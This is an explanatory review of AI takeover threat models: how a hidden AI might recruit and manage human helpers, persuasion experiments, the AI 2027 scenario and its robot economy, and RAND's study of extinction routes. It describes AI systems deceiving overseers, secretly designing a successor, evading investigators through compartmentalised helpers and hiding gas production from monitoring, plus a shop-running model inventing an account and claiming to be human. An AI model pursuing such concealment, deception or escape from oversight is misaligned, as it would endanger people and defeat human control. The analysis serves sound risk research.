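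The length of the delay depends on what the AI is trying to do. An election gives one result every few years, and a failed coup may be the last attempt. The sender of a fraudulent email learns within days whether it worked, and can try a thousand versions at once. Lee's argument therefore works well against an AI that needs to steer a whole society, but it is much weaker against one that needs a few hundred people to do odd jobs, because that AI doesn't have to predict who will agree.

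His third argument comes from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their work strengthened Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who controlled the money, factories and armies that turned the scientists' ideas into results. Lee adds that people could ask a second AI for advice against the first. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree about how soon AI could do without people.

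The wartime scientists are good evidence that brilliant people don't automatically end up in charge. But they mostly wanted their own side to win, and did not try to replace its leaders. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and coordination, and agree with Lee that intelligence alone doesn't establish that an AI is dangerous. But they also note that an AI without formal authority can influence the person who has it, and that an organisation may find it very hard to switch off a system it depends on. In the Sable story, governments could in theory switch off Sable-mini during the pandemic, but they believe that millions of people would die if they did.

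### Loyalty and hired help

Fodor also argued in his 2022 critique that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler changed the world because large numbers of people obeyed them. He attributed this obedience more to their presence, speeches and personal achievements than to their intelligence, and he doubted that an AI could inspire such loyalty through text or video. If it used a human front man, it would depend on that person to keep everyone else loyal. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its money, and if it held its own territory, they could blockade it.

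A commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne. Officials obeyed them even though no public title required it, but some of these rulers lost everything when the officials stopped listening. The commenter also thought a charismatic AI could attract devoted followers directly, and mentioned Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an AI would have advantages over a human cult leader, since "a god that actually responds to prayers" is easier to believe in. The post cites people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots and then acted in ways that served the chatbot's persona. A reader added in the comments that an AI could also persuade one charismatic person to help it.

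Such cases show that chatbots can win some people's devotion. But these may not be the people an AI would need, because someone who is delusional may be bad at running a laboratory or keeping a secret.

Sable mostly avoids the problem by not asking for loyalty. Its helpers work for pay, out of fear or by mistake, as people do for many employers they have never met. A woman in Arizona kept dozens of company laptops running in her home so that North Korea's remote workers would appear to be in the United States. The scheme fooled more than 300 American businesses and earned over $17 million in about three years. In London in 2024, a man who took instructions from Russia's Wagner group over Telegram recruited others to burn down a warehouse that held goods for Ukraine, and they did it for money.

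Both cases support the reply that collaborators need not know or admire whoever is behind the work. They also show the risk, since police arrested the man in London within weeks and a court sent the woman in Arizona to prison for more than eight years. North Korea and Russia could withstand losing them because the police could not arrest either government. An AI in hiding has more to lose if an investigator traces the payments to its servers.

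The risk grows with the number of helpers. Suppose each helper has a 0.1% chance in any month of doing something that exposes the whole operation, independently of the others. With one helper, the chance of exposure within a year is about 1.2%. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Sable defends against this by telling each helper so little that exposing one job doesn't expose the rest. This separation also supports the reply that one plan's failure leaves others, since Sable tries to get into laboratories in several ways at once. The reply fails if the plans share a bank account, a server or a pattern of messages that lets investigators connect them.

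Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the obstacles Sable faces as points where it could be stopped. Better security could prevent the theft of the weights from AI companies and the pandemic from laboratories, and cheap AI models could check what more capable ones write. Kraus finds it especially implausible that intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks and that nobody suspects an AI during a plague lasting years.

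The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes that part of the story harder to believe, because it taught investigators to consider AI agents as suspects. But Anthropic overlooked one of its own incidents for months, and suspecting AI in general is much easier than finding out which of thousands of remote freelancers are copies of the same model.

Ignorant helpers create another difficulty, which Adam Elkus describes in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). He borrows Clausewitz's idea of friction and argues that other people are its greatest source. In most takeover stories, only humans suffer from friction, while people do whatever the machine wants. Elkus compares the AI to Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine almost alone and relied on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus also recalls that Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to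 trick the companies' software into raising fares. He expects that if an AI tried to cheat people, swindlers would cheat it in return.

A helper who doesn't know the purpose of a job has little reason to do it well. The intermediary in the Sable story could take the money, sell the robots and send a photograph of somebody else's barn as proof. Sable could hire a second person to check, or pay only after the work is done. Human employers do the same, but these measures cost money and increase the number of people who know something.

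### Persuading someone once

Fodor asked in 2022 how an AI would acquire the skill to manipulate people. Experiments have since answered much of that question, at least for written conversation. In 2025 a large international group tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet against human persuaders. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 414* that the model was better than the humans at leading people towards both correct and false answers.

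*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It covers four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and prepared for them.

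| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the average AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

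The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It answered almost at once with about 290 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

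So AI can out-argue experts in a chat, but it seems to do so by supplying more material, with no sign of an irresistible technique. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to give.

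Sable would need some of its helpers to do more than change their minds about a policy. The participants had volunteered for a paid study and risked nothing by changing their minds, while a researcher who takes a bribe risks prison. It would be unethical to run an experiment that persuades people to take that kind of risk, so nobody knows how much harder it is.

Some sceptics doubt that anyone can be extraordinarily persuasive. In sales, they argue, success above a fairly low level of skill depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. If that is true, an AI has one advantage, because it can make many attempts with very little effort. If one person in a thousand would agree to a questionable job, an AI that talks to 10,000 people will find about ten helpers. But the other 9,990 or so will have heard the offer and turned it down, and any of them could report it.

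Sable can also counter the fading, because Sable-mini talks to the same people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how much AI persuasion matters in practice may depend on how often people talk to AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that an AI will have the most influence over people who already rely on it as an adviser. Such an AI might convince a leader that a long-serving aide was a traitor, though it couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. This would weaken Lee's wartime argument, since Roosevelt did not rely on Fermi for advice about whom to trust. So far this is only an argument, because none of the experiments described here followed people who had taken advice from a deceptive AI for months.

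### Directing people for months

Running an organisation takes different skills from winning an argument. A manager has to remember what people promised, notice when they haven't done it, spend money sensibly and refuse unreasonable requests, all for months on end. Existing AI systems have a weaker record at this than at winning arguments.

In spring 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also ignored a customer who offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. At one point it claimed to be a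 person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer.

Newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money in Anthropic's own offices, but they remained easy to fool. When *The Wall Street Journal* put a version of the shop in its newsroom in late 2025, the journalists talked it into giving away its stock, including a games console. One journalist used forged board minutes to suspend a second AI that was meant to supervise the first. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

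Most of these failures happened because the AI tended to believe people and give them what they asked for, even though it could do the arithmetic and write a polite refusal. Elkus predicted this weakness, and it would be a serious problem for an AI whose helpers were mostly bribed researchers and criminals. But companies train their models to be helpful to customers, and an AI trained or determined to bargain hard might do much better. The models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so these shops are poor evidence of what the best systems can do now.

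AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks they can't do themselves. *A Study On LLM Agents and What They Can Do*, a post on a forum for video game developers, mentions a service for this called Rent-A-Human. Such a service removes one obstacle from the Sable story, because workers expect the client to be an AI and won't find that odd. It also puts the hiring in one place, where the company running it or the police could look for suspicious jobs.

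Personal agents that can spend their owners' money also make the payments possible, but some have spent that money badly. The same post describes a user who asked an agent running on the program OpenClaw to buy the cheapest possible paperclips. The agent used up £100 finding some that cost 50 pence, then failed to buy them. This is a single anecdote, and a careful owner would have set a limit.

In *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of agents post messages to each other. He asks what will happen when agents have a currency to trade in and people can offer them paid tasks. Agents with their own currency could build up funds that no bank could freeze, which would weaken Fodor's point about money. But they would still have to pay most human helpers in something that covers food and rent, and the exchanges that convert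 digital currencies into ordinary money usually have to identify their customers.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face are the best example of AI organising work on a large scale, but all the workers were copies of a few models, available at any hour without pay. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* describes problems at companies that add AI agents to human teams, where the agents may ignore instructions or waste time and money on tasks that older software could do. Those agents are subordinates, so their failures are weak evidence of how an AI would perform as the boss.

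An AI could leave the management to a skilled manager, but that person would be Fodor's front man, who would sign the lease, hold the bank account and know the staff. If he decided to keep the money, a hidden AI could not take him to court. It could threaten him, as criminal gangs do with dishonest partners, but exposing the fraud would also expose the AI's own business, and carrying out a threat of violence would require hiring somebody else.

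## Building factories and robots: the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, governments and investors openly hire people to build what a superintelligence designs, so it doesn't need a front man. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two endings. In the takeover ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that shows signs of working against them. That AI secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals, and by the end of 2027 Agent-5 is advising much of the American government.

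In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the US. Both countries create special economic zones, where AI acts as central planner and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to construction details.

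Some of the new factories make consumer goods or weapons, but most of the capacity is used to expand production further. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a robot economy cut off from the rest of the world would double in size about once a year, and that trade makes the zones grow faster. New zones open around the world in 2029. By early 2030 the robots have filled these and large parts of the ocean, and a few months later the AI kills nearly everyone.

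Kokotajlo and colleagues were uncertain about these dates. They thought AI could improve up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for the breakthrough, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

Carlsmith had thought this kind of open route to power, with human support, was possible. Agent-5 has to hide its intentions, but it doesn't have to hide its buildings. It depends on millions of workers, as Sable depended on its helpers, but these workers have ordinary jobs and want the project to succeed.

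That leaves delay as the main form of friction. It still gives people some protection, because they could close the zones at any time while the machines need them. A ten-year build would give people many more chances to change their minds than a two-year one.

### Why an AI can't simply take over a factory

People who discuss AI risk online have often assumed that an AI could hack into a factory and make it produce anything. A commenter called anonymousaisafety, whom *Contra EY* quotes at length, replied that no factory on Earth runs entirely without people. In highly automated factories, workers still bring in raw materials, move half-finished goods between production lines, and test or assemble the final product. The machines make a particular set of products, and somebody has to adjust or replace the machines before the factory can make anything else. Even 3D printers can handle only certain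 shapes and materials, and most of what they print is parts that somebody has to finish and bolt together.

The AI would therefore need a new kind of factory, fully automated and adjustable over a network, which people would have to build with existing machinery. They couldn't prepare it in advance, because engineers design a product before they design the machines that make it. Even if the AI bought a factory, or outbid Apple for the services of the chipmaker TSMC, it would still have to order parts and retool the production lines, which would take time.

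Even in a completed factory, a chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product. Customers rarely notice the delay because chip factories run continuously, but it becomes obvious when demand suddenly rises. anonymousaisafety could easily imagine a superintelligence shortening it, but wasn't sure whether to ten weeks or to one. Either would require faster machines, which somebody would have to build and install first.

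This argument is strong against an AI that tries to seize a factory by itself, but weaker against *AI 2027*, where people do the physical work. Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, an analysis that Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept, also starts with people working under AI direction and introduces fully autonomous robot factories only later. With enough willing workers, retooling takes only time and parts, and car companies already do it whenever they introduce a new model.

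### The wartime precedent

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the zones to start by converting existing factories, as US car companies did in the Second World War to make planes and tanks. The converted factories would make robots, the robots would help build better factories, and so on, until the robot economy was as large as the human one.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that he and his colleagues think build times would matter less than critics expect. *AI 2027* assumes that AI companies reach superintelligence mainly through better software, on roughly the chips they already have. Construction would slow things down only afterwards, when a full superintelligence was already planning it. Critics usually imagine a slower cycle, in which slightly better AI automates a few more factories, including chip factories, and the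 new chips make the AI slightly better again, so that every round has to wait for construction.

Alexander's main example is Willow Run in Michigan, where the government asked Ford to build a bomber factory. Three years after the request, the factory was producing a bomber an hour. Alexander attributes this speed to almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's experience building and staffing factories. He expects a superintelligence to have all of these. Investors would want a share in it, and governments would fear falling behind China. It could also buy factories, since OpenAI alone was worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined.

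*AI 2027* then assumes that a superintelligence could do in one year what wartime officials did in three. Alexander is sceptical of this but defers to colleagues who have studied it more closely.

The history of Willow Run gives him some reason to be. Ford was building an existing bomber, the B-24, which another company had been flying since 1939. Even so, the plant produced so few aircraft at first that people nicknamed it "Will It Run". It was short of workers and of housing for them. The army also kept changing the design, so Ford had to alter heavy metal dies it had already made. A better planner might have foreseen some of these problems, but the workers would still have needed housing.

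More recent projects show how much build times depend on what is already in place.

| Project | Time taken | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai (2019) | Just under a year from groundbreaking to the first deliveries | A car that Tesla was already making in California |
| xAI's data centre in Memphis (2024) | 122 days | An empty factory building, and chips that Nvidia was already mass-producing |
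| TSMC's chip factory in Kumamoto, Japan (2022–2024) | About 32 months from the start of construction to mass production | A mature production process and large government subsidies |
| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona (2021–2024) | About three and a half years | A process that TSMC was already running in Taiwan |

The two quick projects support Alexander's argument, since both companies had strong backing and reused a finished design or building. The chip factories are a problem for it, because TSMC also had money, government support and more experience than anyone else. A superintelligence could probably improve on TSMC's schedule, but finishing a factory in a year would mean cutting that schedule by about two-thirds.

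### Turning car factories into robot factories

Building the scenario's million robots a month would take only a small part of the car industry's capacity, at least by weight. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* estimates that the world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 million tonnes in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted factories could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make about 840 million robots a year, and a million a month is less than 2% of that.

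But weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is in its steel body, while a humanoid robot needs dozens of small motors, gears and sensors. Car factories also buy most of their parts, so thousands of suppliers would have to convert as well. A shortage of one part can hold up production of the whole robot. In April 2025, Elon Musk said that Chinese export controls on magnets had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus.

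Benjamin Todd's *Once robots can do physical jobs* makes the same estimate, suggesting that converted car factories might be producing a billion robots a year in under five years. Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, responded by asking for a closer look at how factories would be repurposed, and offered only what he called "wild guesses" of his own.

Others expect a much slower build. In Cotra and Lee's debate, the sceptical side estimated 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human worker to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

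### Permits, turbines and transformers

Factories and data centres also need electricity, which can take longer to secure than the buildings take to construct. Large gas turbines ordered in 2025 were often not due until about 2030. Large transformers, which connect power plants and factories to the grid, took two to three years to arrive. Developers of American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Permits can add more years, and local opposition has delayed or stopped many data centres.

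In *AI 2027*, governments waive the rules that make projects wait for permits. New factories would still need transformers, but much of the delay in getting one comes from queues rather than from manufacturing. In 2021, before demand outgrew the factories, a large transformer took about a year to arrive. A government-backed project could go to the front of the queue. This would work only while the project was small compared with the industry, because a robot economy that doubled every year would soon need more transformers than the world makes. It would then have to build transformer factories too, and find the special steel and skilled workers they need.

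xAI got round the queue in Memphis. The local grid could at first supply only about 8 megawatts, a small fraction of what the data centre needed, so the company brought in mobile gas turbines. It ran them for about a year before the county issued a permit. This shows that a determined company can get power quickly, but also that it may do so by using equipment that is scarce and by moving faster than regulators.

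Solar panels and batteries avoid the wait for turbines, and if they are next to the factory they may not need a grid connection. They are also quick to install. China added about 93 gigawatts of solar panels in May 2025, as developers hurried to finish before the rules on electricity prices changed.

The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, faced these objections again in 2026 over a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Critics asked whether shortages of grid connections, power stations, memory chips and chip factories would delay construction for years, and what would happen if investment collapsed. The group replied that these bottlenecks already cause delays but, as far as it understands them, are not severe enough to prevent the growth it models. It also argued that companies close to fully automating AI research would probably be close to having robots that can build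 and run power plants, mines and chip factories.

The second part of this reply is less convincing than the first, because robots bring back the experimental delay. A robot that works with metal eventually has to practise on real metal, even if it trains in simulation first. People who have worked in industry also say that outsiders underestimate the variety of problems in a factory, where even a basic job like folding sheet metal is very difficult for a machine to learn.

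### How fast could a robot economy double?

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a doubling time of about a year partly because a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. This comparison makes doubling look too easy, because the factory buys its parts and steel from other companies. A robot economy would have to reproduce the steelworks and mines as well.

Damon Binder, a physicist who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, included these in a series of estimates. He used American statistics on what each industry buys from the others, and assumed that robots and computers did all the work and that factories ran at emergency rates. According to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), an economy with today's equipment and energy sources could then grow at a rate of up to 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months. If it ran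 on ordinary solar panels, doubling would take about 17 months, because the panels take so much energy to make.

Binder then asked how much faster a better energy system could grow. The limit depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its energy went into making more panels, the stock of panels could grow by at most a tenth of its size per day. With continuous growth, this gives

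shortest doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 × 10 days ≈ 7 days.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubled every few weeks, panels that lasted one year would be good enough. Binder designed a minimal system with very thin panels, batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, and calculated that it would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

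He then added the energy and time needed to build the smelters and factories that make the system, and the time each material spends in processing. This raised the shortest doubling time to 16 days. Versions with shorter power lines or no batteries had doubling times between 9 and 23 days. Even with 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stayed at about a month or less.

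So electricity would not necessarily keep a robot economy from growing very fast. But Binder's design assumes plenty of robot workers, which the zones in *AI 2027* are still trying to produce, and it uses a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be tighter limits than energy because they have longer supply chains, and his own figures suggest they would be. The 16 days are the doubling time of the power supply alone, and even if energy were free, an economy with today's other equipment would still take about five and a half months to double.

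Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* summarises the wider result of Binder's series as roughly annual doubling if labour were free, even with heavy regulation. This agrees well with *AI 2027*. But both estimates apply only once robots can do nearly all human work, and neither shows how soon that will be. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly wrote that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

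### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Humanoid robot shipments are growing quickly from a very small base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and predicted over 50,000 for the whole year. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

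Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 for the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 for China alone.

Most of these robots don't work in manufacturing or logistics. By Counterpoint's count, in the first half of 2026 more than 60% went into entertainment, research or collecting training data, and another 19% greeted or served customers. Only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, but "commercial" may include much of what Counterpoint counts as entertainment and service. Robots in parks, shops and other public places also accounted for most of the growth in the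 third quarter.

In factories and warehouses, humanoids mainly do standardised jobs such as carrying, sorting and inspecting. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are still "only half as efficient as humans". A robot that works half as fast as a person gets as much done if it works twice as many hours, but only at jobs it can do, and hands and repairs remain difficult. China made 556,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025, compared with 12,800 humanoids, but most of the conventional robots are fixed machines built for a single purpose.

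The United States would start far behind China. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. American zones like those in *AI 2027* would therefore have to build most of the industry first or buy robots from China, the country they were arming against.

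AgiBot's figures also show how easily people can mistake steady production for exponential growth. The company had made 5,000 humanoids by the end of 2025 and 10,000 three months later, as Liao reports in *China's humanoid robot market forms three-player structure at scaling inflection point*. By September it had made 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The total doubled twice in nine months, but AgiBot averaged roughly 1,700 robots a month in both periods. The company said that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

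Across the industry as a whole, average monthly output rose from about 3,700 in the first half of 2026 to about 5,300 in the third quarter, a rate that doubles output about every eight months. This is already close to the pace in *AI 2027*, but the growth comes from people investing in more production, not from robots building robots. It may also slow as the industry grows. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, to more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which means doubling in a little over a year.

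### From 5,300 robots a month to a million

The table starts from 5,300 robots a month in the third quarter of 2026 and shows how production would grow under three constant doubling times. Reaching a million a month takes about seven and a half doublings.

| Doubling time | Monthly output in August 2027 | Monthly output in August 2028 | When output reaches a million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 11,000 | 21,000 | Early 2034 |
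| Three months | 85,000 | 1.4 million | Mid-2028 |
| One month | 22 million | 89 billion | Spring 2027 |

Robot output would have to double about every four months from now on to reach the scenario's million robots a month by the end of 2028. If it kept doubling every eight months, as it has recently, it would reach that level in the second half of 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't assume steady doubling, however, because converting car factories would cause a sudden jump. If the jump came within the scenario's schedule, the robot industry's slow growth beforehand would matter much less.

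With annual doubling, it would take about 10 years to make 100 million robots in total and 13 years to make a billion. This fits the sceptical estimate of 10 to 20 years, so the sceptics and *AI 2027* may disagree less about the doubling time than about how much an initial conversion could achieve.

The row for one month shows why such growth should not be extrapolated very far. By August 2028, the industry would be making 11 robots a month for every person on Earth. Each month's robots would weigh about 7 billion tonnes, while the world makes less than 2 billion tonnes of steel in a year.

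Monthly doubling would run into trouble even earlier because a chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to make. A chip factory has to start enough chips today to meet demand when they are finished. If demand doubles every month, the factory has to start between 9 and 46 chips for each one that robot makers need now. If demand doubles every three months, it has to start two to four, and if demand doubles every year, only 1.2 to 1.4. The wait for chips is therefore a minor problem for the robot economy in *AI 2027* but a severe one for an economy that doubles every month, unless somebody has stockpiled chips or found a much faster way to make them.

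Better robot software would not remove these limits. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that companies can copy software almost instantly but have to manufacture each robot from physical components. Production would lag behind software even if robots became much more capable overnight. A software update could still make existing robots much more useful, for example by letting a machine that now dances in a park work in a factory.

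### Why so few people have done the engineering

Arguments about how fast an AI could build things still rely mostly on comparisons like Willow Run. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but hardly at all about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do and what equipment they have, and estimating how long development would take. Binder's study of energy was the only public example it could think of.

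Epoch AI discusses several reasons why people might not bother to estimate when AI could build specific machines. Some think economists have already done the work, but a forecast of economic growth doesn't show when anyone could build a particular machine. Others point to living things that multiply quickly. *AI 2027* does this too, mentioning insect populations that double in weeks and imagining robots that spread across the oceans like algae. Epoch AI accepts that such examples prove physical things can double very fast, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build.

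Another objection is that the future is too uncertain for such calculations. Epoch AI replies with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It admits that it picked a success and that many failed attempts may have been forgotten. Tsiolkovsky showed only that space travel was possible, and no one could have used his equation to predict that it would take four decades. For a takeover story, the length of the delay matters most, and it is harder to calculate than whether something is possible.

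Critics also argue that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the two sides would at least know which extra abilities they were arguing about. For *AI 2027*, this would mean assuming that such AIs had the robots of late 2026 and a willing human workforce, then calculating how long they would need to build a chip factory, a transformer plant and the suppliers for both.

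## Killing everyone: RAND's three routes to extinction

In *AI 2027*, the robot economy takes about two years to build, but the scenario deals with the killing of nearly everyone in a few sentences. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines that step much more closely. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy. They began as sceptics, as Michael Vermeer explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), an essay for Scientific American.

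The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They also asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, which let them study warheads, diseases and gases without first settling what a future AI would want.

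One convincing scenario would disprove such a hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios can prove it, because there may be another that nobody has thought of. RAND examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, so its results are stronger evidence about these three routes than about extinction in general.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer and colleagues concluded that even if an AI launched them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight). There is only one warhead for about every 680,000 people, and people are too spread out for each warhead to kill that many. Even if the warheads hit the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.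 There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would still be the worst disaster in history. Climate modellers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that it could starve more than five billion people, leaving about three billion alive.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists three ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. An AI could deceive officials with false messages or false technical data. It could also gain control of the weapons without permission. But none of these would increase the number of warheads, so the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

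That conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a catastrophic nuclear winter would become much more likely if rapid industrial growth made the arsenals orders of magnitude larger. But building arsenals that large would take an economy like the one at the end of *AI 2027*, and by then the AI would have little need for a war.

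### Disease

Vermeer and colleagues took disease more seriously. They thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the human population, so a disease would have to kill nearly everyone to cause extinction. The table applies different death rates to a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
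| 99.99994% | About 5,000 |

The team judged that an attacker could probably make a disease nearly 100% lethal, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But even a disease that killed everyone who caught it would leave 820,000 survivors if it missed one person in 10,000.

Many of these survivors would live in communities that had isolated themselves. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

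An AI would therefore have to reach the isolated communities in some other way after the pandemic. By then, many of the people who ran its power stations and data centres would be dead. The RAND report says the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team could not determine whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

### Heating the planet

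An AI that sped up the warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that were still habitable, even if that meant the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer wrote that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

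The full report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The sceptical team came closest to disproving its own hypothesis with a route that gets little attention in takeover stories. But the team was also unsure what AI would contribute, since a government with the same factories could do the same thing without it.

The comparison with plastic makes the route look easier than it is, because the plastics industry took decades and thousands of factories to reach its current output. The AI would also have to hide the production from international monitoring. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned industrial gas, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China. Producing 300 megatons over 20 years would require making more than 1,000 times that amount each year. An AI might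 store the gas until it had enough, but it would then have to hide an enormous amount of storage as well as the factories.

The 2018 case also shows the limits of monitoring, since the emissions had been rising for about five years before the scientists reported them. And monitoring protects people only if somebody can close the factories, so it would be useless against an AI that already controlled the government in charge of them.

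The report considers each route separately but accepts that a capable attacker might combine several. The attack could then succeed even if each method were less effective. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so people could die out long after the attack. Both points weaken the conclusion that extinction would be very hard to cause, though a combined attack would need more preparation and give people more to notice.

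### The four requirements

From the three routes, the team drew up four things an AI would need:

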